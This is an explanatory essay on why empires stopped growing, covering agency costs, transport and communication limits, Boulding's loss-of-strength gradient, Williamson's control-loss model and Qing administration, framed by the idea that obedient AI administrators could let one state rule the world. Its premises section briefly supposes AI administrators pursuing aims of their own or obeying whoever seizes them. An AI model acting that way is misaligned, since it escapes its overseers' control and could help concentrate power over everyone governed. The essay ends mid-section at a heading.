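# Administrative Limits on the Size of Empires, and Whether AI Would Remove Them

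## The argument and the ideas it rests on

An empire is a large state that rules several distinct territories or peoples from one centre, as Rome, Achaemenid Persia, imperial China and the British Empire did. No empire has ever covered the whole inhabited world, and the largest ones eventually lost territory or broke apart. One long-standing explanation is administrative. An emperor cannot govern distant provinces in person and has to rely on governors, soldiers and tax collectors, who can shirk, steal, change sides or rebel. On this account, the resources needed to keep them in line grow with the territory until further conquest is not worthwhile. The explanation now has practical importance because some writers on artificial intelligence expect that AI administrators would not misbehave in these ways. If they are right, and if disobedient officials were what limited empires, a future state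 might grow far larger than any past empire, perhaps until it covered the world.

Definitions of empire vary a little. The economists Roberto Bonfatti and Kerem Cosar reserve the word for large territorial states that impose a common set of institutions across their domain. That suits their subject, modern colonial empires, but it would exclude states whose rulers let local kings keep their power in return for tribute or obedience, which historians call indirect rule. The broader definition includes those states, which matter here because indirect rule was one way to govern with fewer officials.

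### A ruler, a governor and a tax collector

Suppose a province a month's ride from the capital owes its ruler 1,000 sacks of grain a year. The ruler appoints a governor, and the governor hires a tax collector. The collector gathers all 1,000 sacks, hands over 900 and reports that hail ruined some of the fields. The governor keeps 150 and sends 750 to the capital, with a letter about the hail. The ruler reads the letter weeks later and cannot tell whether any hail fell.

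Economists call the ruler in this story a principal and the governor an agent. A principal delegates a task to an agent, who has their own aims and information. The problem arises only when both differ from the principal's. If the governor wanted exactly what the ruler wanted, his private knowledge of the weather would do no harm, and if the ruler could see the fields, he would catch the theft at once and could punish it. The governor is also a principal, since he delegates to the collector, and has the same problem with the collector.

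The ruler can reduce his losses by sending an inspector, at a cost of 50 sacks a year, and raising the governor's pay by 60 sacks so that the governor has a post worth keeping. Suppose theft then falls from 250 sacks to 80. The agency cost is what the principal loses because agents pursue their own aims, plus what he spends on watching and rewarding them. Here it is 80 plus 50 plus 60, or 190 sacks. That is less than 250 but still large, and the governor can bribe the inspector, who is also an agent.

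Theft is also the mildest case, since a governor who commands the local garrison can keep all 1,000 sacks and declare himself king. Coats and Pecquet, two economists who write on Rome, follow the political scientist Margaret Levi in counting agency costs among the limits on how much tax rulers can collect.

Agency costs can be large without limiting an empire's size. If the ruler loses 190 sacks in every province, each province still brings him 810, so he gains by conquering a twentieth province and a fiftieth. For governing costs alone to halt him, each new province must cost more to hold than the one before. A cost of governing that rises faster than the size of what is governed is called an administrative diseconomy of scale. One would arise if, say, the twentieth province were so far away that its governor had months to prepare a revolt before any troops could arrive, or if the ruler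 had so many inspectors that he needed a second set to inspect the first.

### Why a state would stop growing

Size has advantages as well. A court, a mint and a navy cost much the same whether ten provinces pay for them or twenty, so each province pays less as the state grows. A larger state can also field a larger army and offer merchants a larger market with no internal tariffs and one set of courts. The disadvantages are the expense and difficulty of governing, and the discontent of people who live under laws designed for someone else. Alesina and Spolaore's *On the Number and Size of Nations* formally models this trade-off between economies of scale and the difficulty of governing a large and diverse population.

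In an invented example, each province yields 20 units of revenue, and the court and army cost 60 however many provinces there are. Governing the first province costs 1 unit, and each further province costs 2 more than the one before. A ruler with three provinces collects 60, spends 69 and cannot survive. With four he has a surplus of 4, which grows to 40 at ten provinces. An eleventh would bring in 20 and cost 21, so he stops. If some improvement halved the cost of governing every province, he would stop at twenty. If governing cost nothing, each added province would increase his surplus, and the example would imply no limit on the empire's size.

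An empire therefore stops growing when the gain from one more province no longer exceeds the cost of holding it. Bonfatti and Cosar apply this rule to colonial empires, arguing that an imperial power expands until the extra trade from one more territory only just covers the cost of bringing modern government there and keeping it under control.

Rising governing costs can stop an empire's growth, but an empire's limited size does not prove that it was becoming harder to administer. Li and Zhang (2026), in *A Linear Model of Geopolitics*, assume that the cost of governance is proportional to the size of the state, so each added unit of land costs the same to govern. States in their model still stop growing because each addition saves less in trade costs than the one before it.

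The earliest work on the economics of state size that Li and Zhang list is the economist David Friedman's *A Theory of the Size and Shape of Nations* (1977), which treats rulers as competitors for taxable land. Thousand Nations' *Secession Week 2010* (2010), a post on a blog that favours having many more countries, explains the reasoning plainly. When two rulers want the same valley, the one who would raise more revenue from it, given the land he already holds, will spend more on soldiers and diplomacy to get it, and so will usually win. Repeated along every frontier, this contest settles borders that maximise the rulers' combined revenue, after collection costs. The theory concerns only how big states will be, not how big they ought to be.

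The theory's predictions depend on what rulers tax. The article's abstract, reproduced on the blog Isegoria, lists three cases. Where trade is the main source of revenue, states should be large, since a ruler gains by holding an entire trading area. Where rulers live off rent from land, states should be small, since a field cannot move away and a minor prince can presumably tax it as well as an emperor can. Where rulers tax labour, they should close their borders or draw them around a people with a common culture, because such people find it hard to leave. Friedman argued that the pattern fits European history from Roman times onward, though he called his numerical tests preliminary. The tax collector in the earlier example falls under the theory's "collection costs", which help explain borders along with the kind of revenue a ruler seeks.

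Economists dispute how strong the advantages of size are. In a review of *The Size of Nations*, the book in which Alesina and Spolaore later expanded their model, Friedman objected that economists have no general reason to expect economies of scale to outweigh diseconomies in government. He pointed out that even a small country is as big as a very large firm and has a large firm's administrative problems. He also found the book's evidence thin. Bigger countries spent a smaller share of national income on government overall, but they did not spend significantly less per head on defence, where savings from size seem most likely.

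### Rousseau, Kant and Gibbon on size

The idea that large states govern badly is much older than the economic research on it. Moriguchi and Sng (2022) open their survey of the size of states with Aristotle's remark that a very populous city can rarely be well governed. Three eighteenth-century writers put the idea in the forms people still repeat.

In *The Social Contract* (1762, book 2, chapter 9), Jean-Jacques Rousseau argues that a state has a best size, large enough to withstand its neighbours and small enough to be governed well. His first objection to large states is expense. Each city, district and province has its own administration, with viceroys above them, and the same subjects pay for every layer. The leaders have too much business to see anything for themselves, and "the State is governed by clerks." Distant officials try to evade or deceive the central authority, and controlling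 them uses up the public's energy until the state "falls crushed under its own weight."

The last complaint, about distant officials, is an agency cost, though Rousseau does not use the term. He also says that one set of laws cannot suit provinces with different customs and climates, and that people feel little affection for rulers they never see. Perfectly honest governors would not solve either problem. Rousseau recognized that weak states risk conquest, but he thought a statesman should give this reason to expand less weight than the internal reasons for staying small.

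Immanuel Kant argued in *Perpetual Peace* (1795) that many states living in constant danger of war were better than a single world monarchy. He thought that "laws always lose in vigor what government gains in extent", and that a universal monarchy would decline into a soulless despotism and then into anarchy. Kant believed that every ruler would nonetheless like to govern the whole world, but that nature prevents this by keeping peoples apart through differences of language and religion. He therefore had two reasons to expect a divided world, and only the first, that laws weaken as a state grows, concerns administration.

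In *General Observations on the Fall of the Roman Empire in the West*, published in 1781 with the third volume of his history of Rome, Edward Gibbon called Rome's decline "the natural and inevitable effect of immoderate greatness." He explains it through the conduct of soldiers and emperors, although the phrase sounds like a law of nature. Legions on distant campaigns took on the habits of mercenaries and turned first against the republic and later against the emperors. The emperors, afraid for their own safety, won the soldiers' loyalty by relaxing their discipline, which ruined them as an army. In principal-agent terms, the soldiers were agents who had become strong enough to dictate to their principals. Although Gibbon calls the story of Rome's ruin "simple and obvious", he also blames the division of the empire between two courts, the influence of Christianity and the pressure of peoples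 from beyond the Rhine and Danube. He notes, too, that the eastern half survived long after the western half fell.

Coats and Pecquet read Gibbon as showing that the costs of conquest rose while the benefits fell, and they rightly fault him for not working out who received the benefits and who bore the costs. A general can grow rich on a war that loses money for the treasury, so an empire may expand well past the point where, by the calculation in the previous section, its ruler should stop. None of the three eighteenth-century writers measured anything in these passages, so historical evidence is needed to judge whether the mechanisms they described were strong enough to fix the borders of real empires.

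### The four premises

The modern version of the argument begins with companies. In *AGI will drastically increase economies of scale*, a short essay on an online forum about AI safety, Wei Dai (2019) notes that firms tend to grow to a certain size and then stop. Dai's explanation is that the cost of coordinating people rises faster than their number and eventually cancels the advantages of being big. Dai then imagines a company whose workers are all artificial general intelligences (AGIs), meaning AIs able to do roughly the full range of human intellectual work, and are all trying to do what the chief executive wants. Such a company would avoid almost all the internal costs that come from people wanting different things, which Dai says include principal-agent problems and the expense of monitoring and auditing.

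From companies Dai moves to countries. Some government, the essay suggests, may see the advantage and place its whole economy under one such AI, perhaps one that answers to a supreme leader, and it would then out-compete any country that declined to do the same and had no other advantage to make up for it. Dai does not discuss Rome or China. To turn the essay into a claim about empires, one has to add some history, and the full argument then has four premises:

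1. Agency costs rose with the size of the state.
2. These costs were what stopped empires from growing, or what broke them up.
3. AI administrators and automated enforcement would remove these costs.
4. With these costs gone, nothing else would keep the world divided among separate governments.

Together these four ideas imply that one state could come to govern the world and keep governing it. The conclusion needs all four, and any one of them could be false even if the others were true. Governors may have stolen the same share from every province, so that agency costs were heavy and grew with the empire but did not limit its size. Or those costs may have risen steeply, but a desert or a strong neighbour stopped the armies first. Invaders can also destroy an empire whose tax collectors are no more corrupt than before. AI administrators may have aims of their own, or may obey whoever gains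 control of them. Even if they were flawless, the world might still have many states, because rival governments might have them too or enough people might insist on ruling themselves.

If the premise about AI is only partly true, the limit on size rises but does not disappear. In the invented figures above, halving the cost of government moved the limit from ten provinces to twenty, and the limit disappeared only when the cost fell to zero. Evidence that AI would make large states cheaper to run therefore supports the claim that states would grow larger, which is much weaker than the claim that one state would absorb the rest.

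## Distance: the cost of sending orders, news and troops

Even if every governor in an empire were honest and wanted exactly what the ruler wanted, a far province would cost more to govern than a near one, because news, orders, soldiers and grain all have to travel farther. If raiders cross the frontier of the governor in the earlier example, who is a month's ride from the capital, the ruler hears of it a month later. Even if he replies the same day, his orders arrive two months after the raid, when the raiders may have gone home or taken the province. The governor can act on his own judgement instead, and a loyal governor will often judge well, but he does not know whether the ruler is about to need the same troops on another frontier. Any army the ruler sends moves more slowly than his letter and needs food on the way.

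These losses occur even when no one cheats, so they are not agency costs, and a more obedient governor would not reduce them. If distance explains more of the limit on an empire's size, disobedient officials explain less of it.

### Couriers in Persia, Rome and China

The Achaemenid kings of Persia, whose empire stretched from the Aegean to the Indus, kept relays of mounted couriers. The classicist Peter Jones retells in the *Spectator* how Xerxes used them to send home news of his naval defeat at Salamis. A fresh horse and rider waited for each day of travel, and the Greek historian Herodotus thought that nothing human went faster. Herodotus wrote that the royal road from Sardis, near the Aegean coast, to Susa, in the south-west of modern Iran, took ninety days to walk, but he did not record how long the couriers took.

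The Roman emperor Augustus created a state post about 20 BC, using relays of messengers on the Persian model. According to History of Information's *The Cursus publicus*, he later had one man carry each message the whole way. This was slower, but the recipient could question the messenger about things the letter left out, and Augustus evidently thought the extra information worth the delay. The Biblical Archaeology Society's *Ancient Life* puts Roman mail carts at 50 miles (80 km) a day and relay teams carrying the most urgent messages at 170 miles (270 km). At the relay teams' speed, the roughly 2,400 km road from Sardis to Susa would take nine days.

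Gibbon writes in a note to his second chapter that Caesarius, a high-ranking magistrate under the emperor Theodosius, left Antioch at night with post-horses and reached Constantinople, 665 miles away, about noon on the sixth day. He averaged about 120 miles a day and presumably had to stop to sleep, so 170 miles a day is believable for a letter carried without stopping.

When the Taiping rebels captured Wuchang in 1853, the news took 8 days to reach the Qing court in Beijing, about 1,000 km away, according to *Size and Dynastic Decline* (Sng 2011). That is about 125 km a day, or somewhat more if the riders' road was longer than Sng's round figure. Sng also reports that an official report of the highest priority took 10 days between Beijing and Shanghai. More than eighteen centuries after Augustus, news of a lost city still reached the emperor at the speed of a horse. Sng is mainly concerned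 with how slow news made officials harder to supervise and so kept taxes low far from the capital.

### Moving grain and soldiers

An army is harder to send a long way than a letter because it needs tons of food every day. In an invented example, a mule carries 100 kg of grain, and the mule and its driver together eat 5 kg a day. If they walk five days out from the depot and back, they eat 50 kg and deliver the other 50. If they walk ten days out and back, they eat the whole load and deliver nothing. At 30 km a day, the mule's range is therefore 300 km. Adding more mules doesn't extend it, because each mule and its driver eat from that mule's load. Commanders could get round this limit by using boats or by taking food from the country they crossed, which worked in a fertile district after the harvest but failed in a desert.

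In the Roman Empire, moving goods by boat was far cheaper than moving them by wagon. The historian Walter Scheidel and his collaborators built ORBIS, a computer model of travel in the empire around AD 200 that includes about 85,000 km of road, 28,000 km of rivers and canals, and 900 sea routes. *The shape of the Roman world* (Scheidel 2013) bases its freight charges on an edict of 301 in which the emperor Diocletian set maximum prices. Moving a load a given distance cost 5 times as much downriver as by sea, 10 times as much upriver and 52 times as much by wagon. The price of shipping a sack of wheat 1,000 km across the Mediterranean would have paid for about 19 km by road.

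All of this depends on one list of legal price ceilings, and History Today's *Getting the Measure of Ancient Rome* stresses how little other evidence survives for Roman speeds and costs. The gap between road and sea costs also looks wide compared with later ones. In early eighteenth-century England the cost ratio of sea to river to road was 1 to 5 to 23, and in Song China and late medieval France transport by wagon cost about seven times as much as by river boat. Scheidel suspects that Roman sea freight was unusually cheap because the empire had suppressed most piracy and toll-taking. He adds that halving the ratio between road and sea costs would change the overall picture very little.

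Pottery provides a partial check on the edict's ratios. Flückiger, Hornung and colleagues (2022), in *Roman Transport Network Connectivity and Economic Integration*, used the edict's relative rates to work out the cheapest route between each pair of regions in western Europe. They also counted more than 242,000 excavated pieces of a mass-produced Roman tableware whose workshops archaeologists can identify. A route that cost 1 percent more carried about 1.5 percent less pottery, after they allowed for straight-line distance and geography. Because the pottery evidence is independent of the edict, this result suggests that the ratios were roughly right. However, it concerns merchants, and a general might pay for road transport that no merchant would.

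Scheidel argues that Rome generally conquered places that were easy to reach before places that were expensive to reach, and that the same costs shaped the empire's later division. The order of conquest fits his model, but a simpler motive, revenue, might also explain it, because the coasts of the Mediterranean had rich cities that were ready to pay taxes.

### Boulding's loss-of-strength gradient

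In *Conflict and Defense* (1962), the economist Kenneth Boulding turned these costs into a theory of borders. He assumed that a power is strongest at home and that the strength it can use elsewhere falls steadily with distance, at a rate called the loss-of-strength gradient. Anderton and Carter point out in *Geography and Technology of Conflict* (2012) that he adapted the idea from economic theories of spatial competition, which address questions such as how two shops on one road divide the customers.

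Put two powers, A and B, at the ends of a line of length D. Let a and b be their strengths at home, and let p and q be the strength each loses per kilometre. At a point x kilometres from A, A's strength is a − p·x. B has to cover the remaining D − x kilometres, so its strength there is b − q·(D − x). The border lies where the two are equal:

a − p·x = b − q·(D − x)

which gives

x = (a − b + q·D) / (p + q)

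In an invented example, A has a home strength of 100 and B of 80, their capitals are 1,000 km apart, and each loses 0.1 units of strength per kilometre. Then x = (100 − 80 + 100) / 0.2 = 600. The border lies 600 km from A's capital and 400 km from B's, and each side can bring a strength of 40 to it.

If A builds better roads and halves its rate of loss to 0.05, x becomes 120 / 0.15 = 800. The border moves 200 km towards B without A recruiting more soldiers. A would need to raise its home strength from 100 to 140 to get the same result at the old rate of loss. If B also halves its rate, the border moves back only to 700 km, so an improvement that both sides share still favours the side that is stronger at home.

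A can conquer all of B once it can reach B's capital with more strength than B has there, which means that a − p·D must exceed b. In the example, this happens when A's rate of loss falls below 0.02, a fifth of the original. B's rate doesn't matter, because B has no distance to cover at home. A power can therefore absorb a weaker neighbour even if it still loses some strength over distance. But if two powers have equal home strength and equal rates of loss, the border stays at the midpoint however low those rates fall.

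The same arithmetic applies to revolts, since Anderton and Carter note that a rebel group's hideout in a jungle or in mountains can also be a home base. At the original rate, A has only 10 units of strength left 900 km from its capital. Rebels based there could hold their ground with 11, although A's strength at home is nine times theirs.

Boulding's line is a simplification, and nobody has measured an empire's strength in units. *The Supply Side Determinants of Territory and Conflict* gives the gradient a firmer theoretical basis by starting from the costs of producing violence and carrying it over a distance. In its laboratory experiment, raising the fixed cost of entering a conflict made each side more likely to end up with its own territory, as the theory predicted. This supports the reasoning, though an experiment with paid volunteers is limited evidence about Roman legions.

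### Sea power and forward bases

In *Strength, Interest and New Technologies* (1968), the American strategist Albert Wohlstetter argued against Americans who wanted to withdraw from distant commitments. Some of them assumed that power falls in proportion to distance. He replied that this had never been true, because supplying an army by water had generally been cheaper and easier than supplying it by land.

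Wohlstetter also pointed to studies of several possible war zones, which showed that each side could carry far more over the long haul than it could move inside the theatre of war, where harbours, roads, climate and terrain set the limit. The United States could deliver four times as much to the border between Thailand and Laos from 8,500 miles away as China could from 450. He estimated that if the Korean War had been 2,000 miles further from America, its annual cost would have risen by less than 0.3 percent.

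These figures rule out a gradient measured in miles, but not one measured by the cost of getting there, and Boulding's equation works equally well with cost. *Risk Distance* (Demarest, Welch and Bartles, 2016) separates the two, using "cost distance" for the time, money and other resources that a journey takes. Measured by cost, the Roman Empire was much more compact than it looks on a map, because its provinces lay around a sea. Wohlstetter's numbers also describe an industrial power with a huge merchant fleet, at a time when the long haul had become the cheap part of the journey. An emperor who had to supply an inland frontier by mule did not have that advantage.

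Forward bases also weaken the gradient. According to Demarest and colleagues, Boulding himself thought that the United States would gain more by stationing forces in Europe than by increasing its total power. A ruler can stock a base slowly and cheaply in peacetime and then fight from it. In the invented example, if A keeps a strength of 70 at a base 600 km out and loses 0.1 per kilometre from there, the border moves from 600 km to 750 km. The Roman legions on the frontiers worked in this way, but this placed large armies far from the emperor. Scheidel observes that under the emperors, the time frontier armies needed to reach the centre came to matter more than the time troops needed to march out from it.

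### Delay and the cost of force

Distance therefore delayed communication and made it expensive to move people and supplies, and technology has affected these two problems very differently. In the Wuchang case, if the only spare army had been at Beijing, the news would have taken 8 days to arrive and the troops about 33 more to march back, at the 30 km a day that Scheidel assumes for Roman armies (a rate he thinks may be high for long expeditions). If Beijing had instead sent orders to a commander on the spot, the exchange of messages alone would have taken 16 days. A telegraph line would have cut that exchange to minutes, but the march from Beijing would still have taken about 33 days.

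Telecommunications has since removed delay as a practical obstacle to governing anywhere on Earth, though delay would be an obstacle again between star systems. In 1968 Wohlstetter pointed out that a satellite makes the distance between two ground stations unimportant, whereas the cost of an undersea cable rises with its length. He expected satellites to allow much more detailed central control of distant wars.

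The cost of moving military force has fallen but not disappeared. Boulding came to think that cheaper transport and long-range missiles were flattening his gradient. Half a century later, the American military analysts Demarest and colleagues mapped where the United States could prudently send an armoured brigade uninvited. Their map left out the great majority of the world's land. They also repeat a story from their office, for which they had no written source, that an American soldier's lunch in the Arghandab district of Afghanistan might cost about $130 by the time trucks had brought it from the port of Karachi. According to rumour, $20 of that went to the Taliban along the way.

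The map records the analysts' own judgements, which they invite readers to challenge, and physical distance explains only some of them. Canada borders the United States and is easy to reach, yet they place it out of bounds because they think the moral and political consequences of invading it would be prohibitive. Wohlstetter had earlier made a similar point about government, writing that the ability to fight in a country does not translate directly into political authority over it. His example was Cuba, which was tiny, nearby and hostile.

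## Layers of officials: how control is lost in a hierarchy

A telegraph line can carry an order across an empire in minutes, but a ruler with thousands of officials cannot write to each of them, read all their replies and notice which ones are lying. He has to put some officials in charge of others. A superior's span of control is the number of subordinates he directly supervises. *Optimal Hierarchies in Firms* (Goubko and Mishin) reports that it varies from 4 to 10 in most organisations.

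A ruler with a span of ten directs ten officials himself. If each of them directs ten more, the bottom rank has 100 people, and every further level multiplies that number by ten. A state that needs a million people working on the ground needs seven levels, counting the ruler as the first, or ten levels if the span is five. Every order has to pass down through all these levels, and every report has to pass back up.

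### Williamson's model of control loss

Oliver Williamson's *Hierarchical Control and Optimum Firm Size* (1967) used this chain of levels to explain why firms do not grow for ever. Williamson drew on a lecture in which Boulding, who also proposed the loss-of-strength gradient, said that the heads of large, authoritarian organisations were likely to be "operating in purely imaginary worlds".

Experiments by the psychologist Frederic Bartlett suggested how this could happen. He had people pass a story or a drawing along a chain, each working only from the previous person's version. Names and numbers were usually lost within a few steps, and some opinions turned into their opposites, although the participants often believed they had passed on everything important. In one chain of eighteen people, a drawing of an owl ended up as a recognisable cat.

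Williamson used α, a number between 0 and 1, for the share of a superior's intentions that a subordinate fulfils. The rest is control loss. Some of it comes from garbled messages, and some from the limits of the person at the top, who can learn about a new division only by giving less attention to the old ones. Both losses occur even when subordinates want exactly what their superior wants, and are worse when they have other aims.

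If s is the span of control and n is the number of levels, the bottom level has s^(n−1) workers. An order reaches them through n − 1 links, and only a share α survives each link, so the share that reaches the bottom is α^(n−1). The firm's effective output is then proportional to

(αs)^(n−1)

With α = 0.9 and seven levels, the share is 0.9 to the sixth power, or about 53 percent. A million officials with a span of ten therefore do the work of about 531,000 perfectly directed ones. If the span is five and there are ten levels, the share falls to about 39 percent.

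The multiplication depends on nobody lower down correcting what someone higher up has garbled. That assumption seems reasonable for a figure lost from a report, but less so for a foolish order, because an experienced local official can often guess what the ruler meant.

### The largest worthwhile size

Suppose the workers at the bottom are tax collectors. Each is paid 10 sacks of grain and would bring in 20 if he did exactly what the ruler wanted. Each superior earns twice as much as the officials directly below him, and the ruler's household costs twice as much as one of his immediate subordinates. The span is ten and α is 0.9.

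| Levels | Collectors | Sacks collected | Sacks spent on pay | Surplus |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 100 | 1,620 | 1,240 | 380 |
| 4 | 1,000 | 14,580 | 12,480 | 2,100 |
| 5 | 10,000 | 131,220 | 124,960 | 6,260 |
| 6 | 100,000 | 1,180,980 | 1,249,920 | −68,940 |

The ruler does best with five levels and would lose money with six. Payroll barely changes between the rows, rising from 12.4 sacks per collector with three levels to 12.5 with six, because high officials are highly paid but few. But the amount each collector brings in falls by a tenth with every added level, from 16.2 sacks with three levels to 11.8 with six. Goubko and Mishin credit the economist Martin Beckmann with an early version of the point about payroll. In his 1960 model, administrative pay grew roughly in line with the firm and so could not limit its size.

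Mookherjee (2009), in *Incentives in Hierarchies*, a survey of the economic models, gives Williamson's general formula for the best number of levels:

n* = 1 + [log(w/P) + log(s/(s − β)) + log(log s / log(αs))] / log α

Here w is the pay of a bottom worker, P is what that worker would bring in under perfect control, and β is the ratio of pay between one level and the next. The figures in the example give n* = 5.02. The best number of levels grows without limit as α approaches 1.

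The result is very sensitive to α. If the loss at each link falls from 10 percent to 5, the best number of levels in the example rises from five to ten. A hierarchy of ten levels has a billion collectors, more than any state could use, so halving the control loss would in practice remove the limit. In the first section's example, by contrast, halving the cost of governing only doubled the number of provinces.

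In a fuller version of the model, Williamson let α fall as the span widens, since a superior with more subordinates can attend less to each. A ruler who narrows the span therefore gets closer supervision but needs more levels of officials. In this version, larger firms have more levels and narrower spans, though Mookherjee suspects that this result depends on the particular formula Williamson chose for α.

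The best span may also differ from one level to another. In *The Optimum Span of Control in a Pure Hierarchy*, which weighs wages against the cost of slow decisions, the best spans widen towards the bottom, presumably because adding a few managers near the top speeds up decisions and adds little to the total payroll.

### Calvo and Wellisz on supervision

Williamson took α as given and did not explain why subordinates carry out 90 percent of an order rather than 50 or 100. Calvo and Wellisz (1978), in *Supervision, Loss of Control, and the Optimum Size of the Firm*, instead modelled workers who choose how hard to work based on their pay and their chance of being caught idling. They found that control loss need not limit a firm's size.

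In one model, a supervisor divides his time equally among his subordinates. The employer pays a worker only for the time he worked if the supervisor finds out how much that was, and pays the full wage otherwise. Workers therefore work harder when the chance of detection is higher. An owner who supervises everyone himself soon reaches a limit on how many workers he can manage, because each new worker reduces his chance of catching any given one.

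The owner can hire supervisors, but they would also rather idle, so someone has to supervise them. What happens next depends on whether people know when their superior is watching:

- Suppose they do know. They work while he watches and stop when he leaves, so ten collectors who are to work four days a week need forty days of watching a week between them. A supervisor who works four days supplies only four, so the collectors need ten supervisors, who need ten superiors of their own. However many levels the owner adds, someone at the top has to supply forty days of watching every week, and the owner has only seven.
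- Suppose they do not know. The possibility of a visit is then enough to keep each collector at work for most of the week, and one supervisor can cover ten of them. The combination of pay and checking that works for collectors also works for supervisors, and for the supervisors' superiors. The owner can copy the same arrangement at every level.

If a small firm with one level of supervision earns more than its owner could earn alone, the second arrangement earns more with each added level, and Mookherjee shows that its profit grows without bound. Losses do not compound across levels as they do in Williamson's model, because an idle supervisor makes the firm less likely to catch idle collectors but does not garble the work of busy ones.

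Later economists tried to restore the limit. In Yingyi Qian's 1994 model, a firm's revenue depends on the efforts of every official in the chain multiplied together, so losses compound again if nobody can be induced to work full time. Mookherjee concludes that this produces a limit, but objects that Qian assumes the multiplication without explaining why a supervisor's effort should matter except through its effect on the people he supervises. Goubko and Mishin read the same model as showing that profit keeps rising with size. In their own model, either result is possible with realistic values. Forty years after Williamson, theorists had therefore not settled whether imperfect supervision limits an organisation's size.

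The arrangement that permits unlimited growth works only if officials cannot predict when someone will check on them. In an empire, an inspector who had to ride for a month to reach a province would often arrive after the news that he was coming. Distance could therefore make supervision worse, largely regardless of how many levels the hierarchy had.

### Inspectors who can be bribed

Calvo and Wellisz also assumed that supervisors report honestly. The economist Jean Tirole dropped this assumption in a 1986 model, which Mookherjee sets out in detail. The model closely fits the hail story from the first section. An inspector sometimes finds proof of how good the harvest was, which he can hide but not fake. If the ruler pays him a fixed salary, the inspector loses nothing by hiding proof of a good harvest, and the governor will pay him to do so.

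Suppose the governor gains 100 sacks by claiming that hail ruined the crop. He can offer the inspector up to 100 sacks to keep quiet. To outbid him, the ruler has to promise the inspector at least 100 sacks for proof of a good harvest. The ruler can also make lying less profitable, for example by reducing what the governor earns in good years, but then the governor has less reason to raise a large harvest. An inspector who can be bribed is usually still worth hiring, though he is worth less than an honest one, and the province may produce less than it would with no inspector.

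It is unclear whether such collusion gets worse with size. Mookherjee describes an example by Datta in which collusion limits the firm's size, because auditors compare reports from successive levels and are less likely to find inconsistencies in a larger firm. In a model by Tsumagari, supervisors have overlapping territories and the owner checks their reports against each other. That firm can grow without limit by adding supervisors side by side instead of in new layers.

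### Hierarchies that exist to share knowledge

These models all treat supervisors mainly as a way to make other people work. Luis Garicano, in *Hierarchies and the Organization of Knowledge in Production* (2000), gave a different reason for having levels, which would apply even if everyone were honest and hard-working. Learning to solve a problem takes time, so it is wasteful for everyone to learn to solve rare ones. Workers should therefore learn to solve the common problems and pass the rest to specialists.

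Suppose each of a hundred magistrates hears 1,000 cases a year. Any trained magistrate can settle 900 of them, which concern debts, boundaries and petty theft. He refers the other 100 to a superior who has studied more difficult law and can handle 1,000 referred cases a year, so one superior serves ten magistrates. The superior settles 900 of these cases and sends 100 further up. This produces a pyramid with a span of ten, like the one in Williamson's model, although the superiors do not supervise the officials below them.

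Each level in this pyramid adds knowledge, whereas in Williamson's model each level only loses some of the ruler's intention. Technology can move decisions down or up the pyramid. If learning becomes easier, say because the state prints a clear legal code, magistrates settle more cases themselves. If asking becomes easier, magistrates learn less and refer more cases to their superiors. In both cases one superior can serve more magistrates. The same reasoning applies to any workers for whom learning and asking take time or effort, including AI agents that divide a task among themselves.

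Garicano and Rossi-Hansberg, who helped develop the theory, review the evidence in *Knowledge-Based Hierarchies* (2015). They conclude that it has so far confirmed many of the theory's main implications, but they call the empirical literature nascent. Even so, Garicano's account gives a strong reason to doubt that loyalty would make levels of officials unnecessary, because a ruler with perfectly obedient governors would still need someone to answer the questions that the governors could not.

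### What changes when the firm is a state

The arithmetic of spans and levels applies to any organisation, and messages can get garbled in an army as easily as in a factory. But a state differs from a firm in at least three ways that affect the argument.

Unlike a firm, whose customers can refuse to buy, a state takes taxes by force and can collect far more than its collectors cost. In the example above, officials' pay took up more than half of what perfect collectors would have brought in. If each collector could have brought in 100 sacks instead of 20, with everything else unchanged, the best number of levels would be about twenty, which implies more collectors than there have ever been people. Control loss therefore limits a state's size only where governing already uses up a large share of revenue. The costs of governing include garrisons, though, which could be very expensive.

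A badly run firm loses money until it shrinks, closes or finds a buyer, but a badly run state may stay for generations larger than its ruler can usefully govern, until a neighbour or a rebel takes part of it. An empire's size at one moment is therefore little evidence of whether it had grown past its best size.

The third difference is that a subordinate can take over part of a state. A branch manager can steal from the till, but he cannot take the branch for himself, because courts and police outside the firm will enforce the owner's claim. A governor with troops faces no such outside authority. In Williamson's formula α is never below zero, so the worst a subordinate can do is contribute nothing. But a rebellious governor turns the ruler's own soldiers and grain against him, and one such governor may do more harm than a hundred lazy ones.

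### Inspectors and reports in imperial China

In imperial China, the county was the lowest level of the central government and the only one whose officials governed ordinary people directly. A prefect supervised about ten county magistrates on average, though Qingzhou prefecture in Shandong, established in 1367, had thirteen counties and a subprefecture. Under the Qing (1644–1912), the prefectures of China proper were grouped into eighteen provinces. This made about four levels from emperor to magistrate, leaving aside the ministries in the capital and some intermediate offices. At Williamson's illustrative rate of 0.9 per step, about 73 percent of an order would reach the county.

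The Qing kept the chain this short by appointing few officials. By the nineteenth century an average county held well over 200,000 people, and its magistrate was responsible for every branch of government, including the courts. He relied on clerks, messengers and local leaders whom no official supervised closely. A count of official levels leaves out the control lost among these people.

The emperors also sent out inspectors, who tended to become a further level of government. In 106 BC the Han dynasty divided its territory into thirteen provinces and gave each an inspector, who audited the officials running its districts but did not replace them. At various times the court instead appointed governors of higher rank to the same provinces. More than a thousand years later, under the Yuan and Ming dynasties, arrangements for supervising the prefectures again became permanent provinces. An official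 who stays in a region long enough to learn what its prefects are hiding is also in a good position to start giving them orders, and the emperor then needs another official to supervise him.

Qing emperors tried to bypass the levels of officials by having some reports sent directly to them. The Kangxi emperor (reigned 1661–1722) let selected officials send him sealed reports, and his son, the Yongzheng emperor, extended the privilege to many more. The emperor read these palace memorials himself and replied on them in red ink. Two officials in the same province could report on each other without either knowing what the other had written, which made collusion riskier, much as overlapping territories do in Tsumagari's model. But the system depended on how much one man could read, so it could not grow with the empire. It also did little to expose abuses that benefited everyone who could write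 to the throne, such as extortion by magistrates who shared the proceeds with their superiors.

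## Tax collectors: why large empires taxed lightly

The emperor's tax collectors were the same county magistrates whose extortion the palace memorials failed to expose. Land taxes supplied more than 80 percent of Qing revenue, and about 1,500 magistrates each had to collect them in one county and send Beijing its share. A magistrate's salary was 45 to 80 taels of silver a year, plus an official supplement of 400 to 2,259 taels. A tael was about 37 grams, and feeding and clothing one person for a year cost roughly 7 taels in 1800.

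The Qing emperor had no parliament that could refuse him money, yet he collected very little. Sng argues that the emperor kept taxes low because his magistrates were already taking so much from the peasants, and he could not watch them closely enough to stop it.

### Sng's model of extortion

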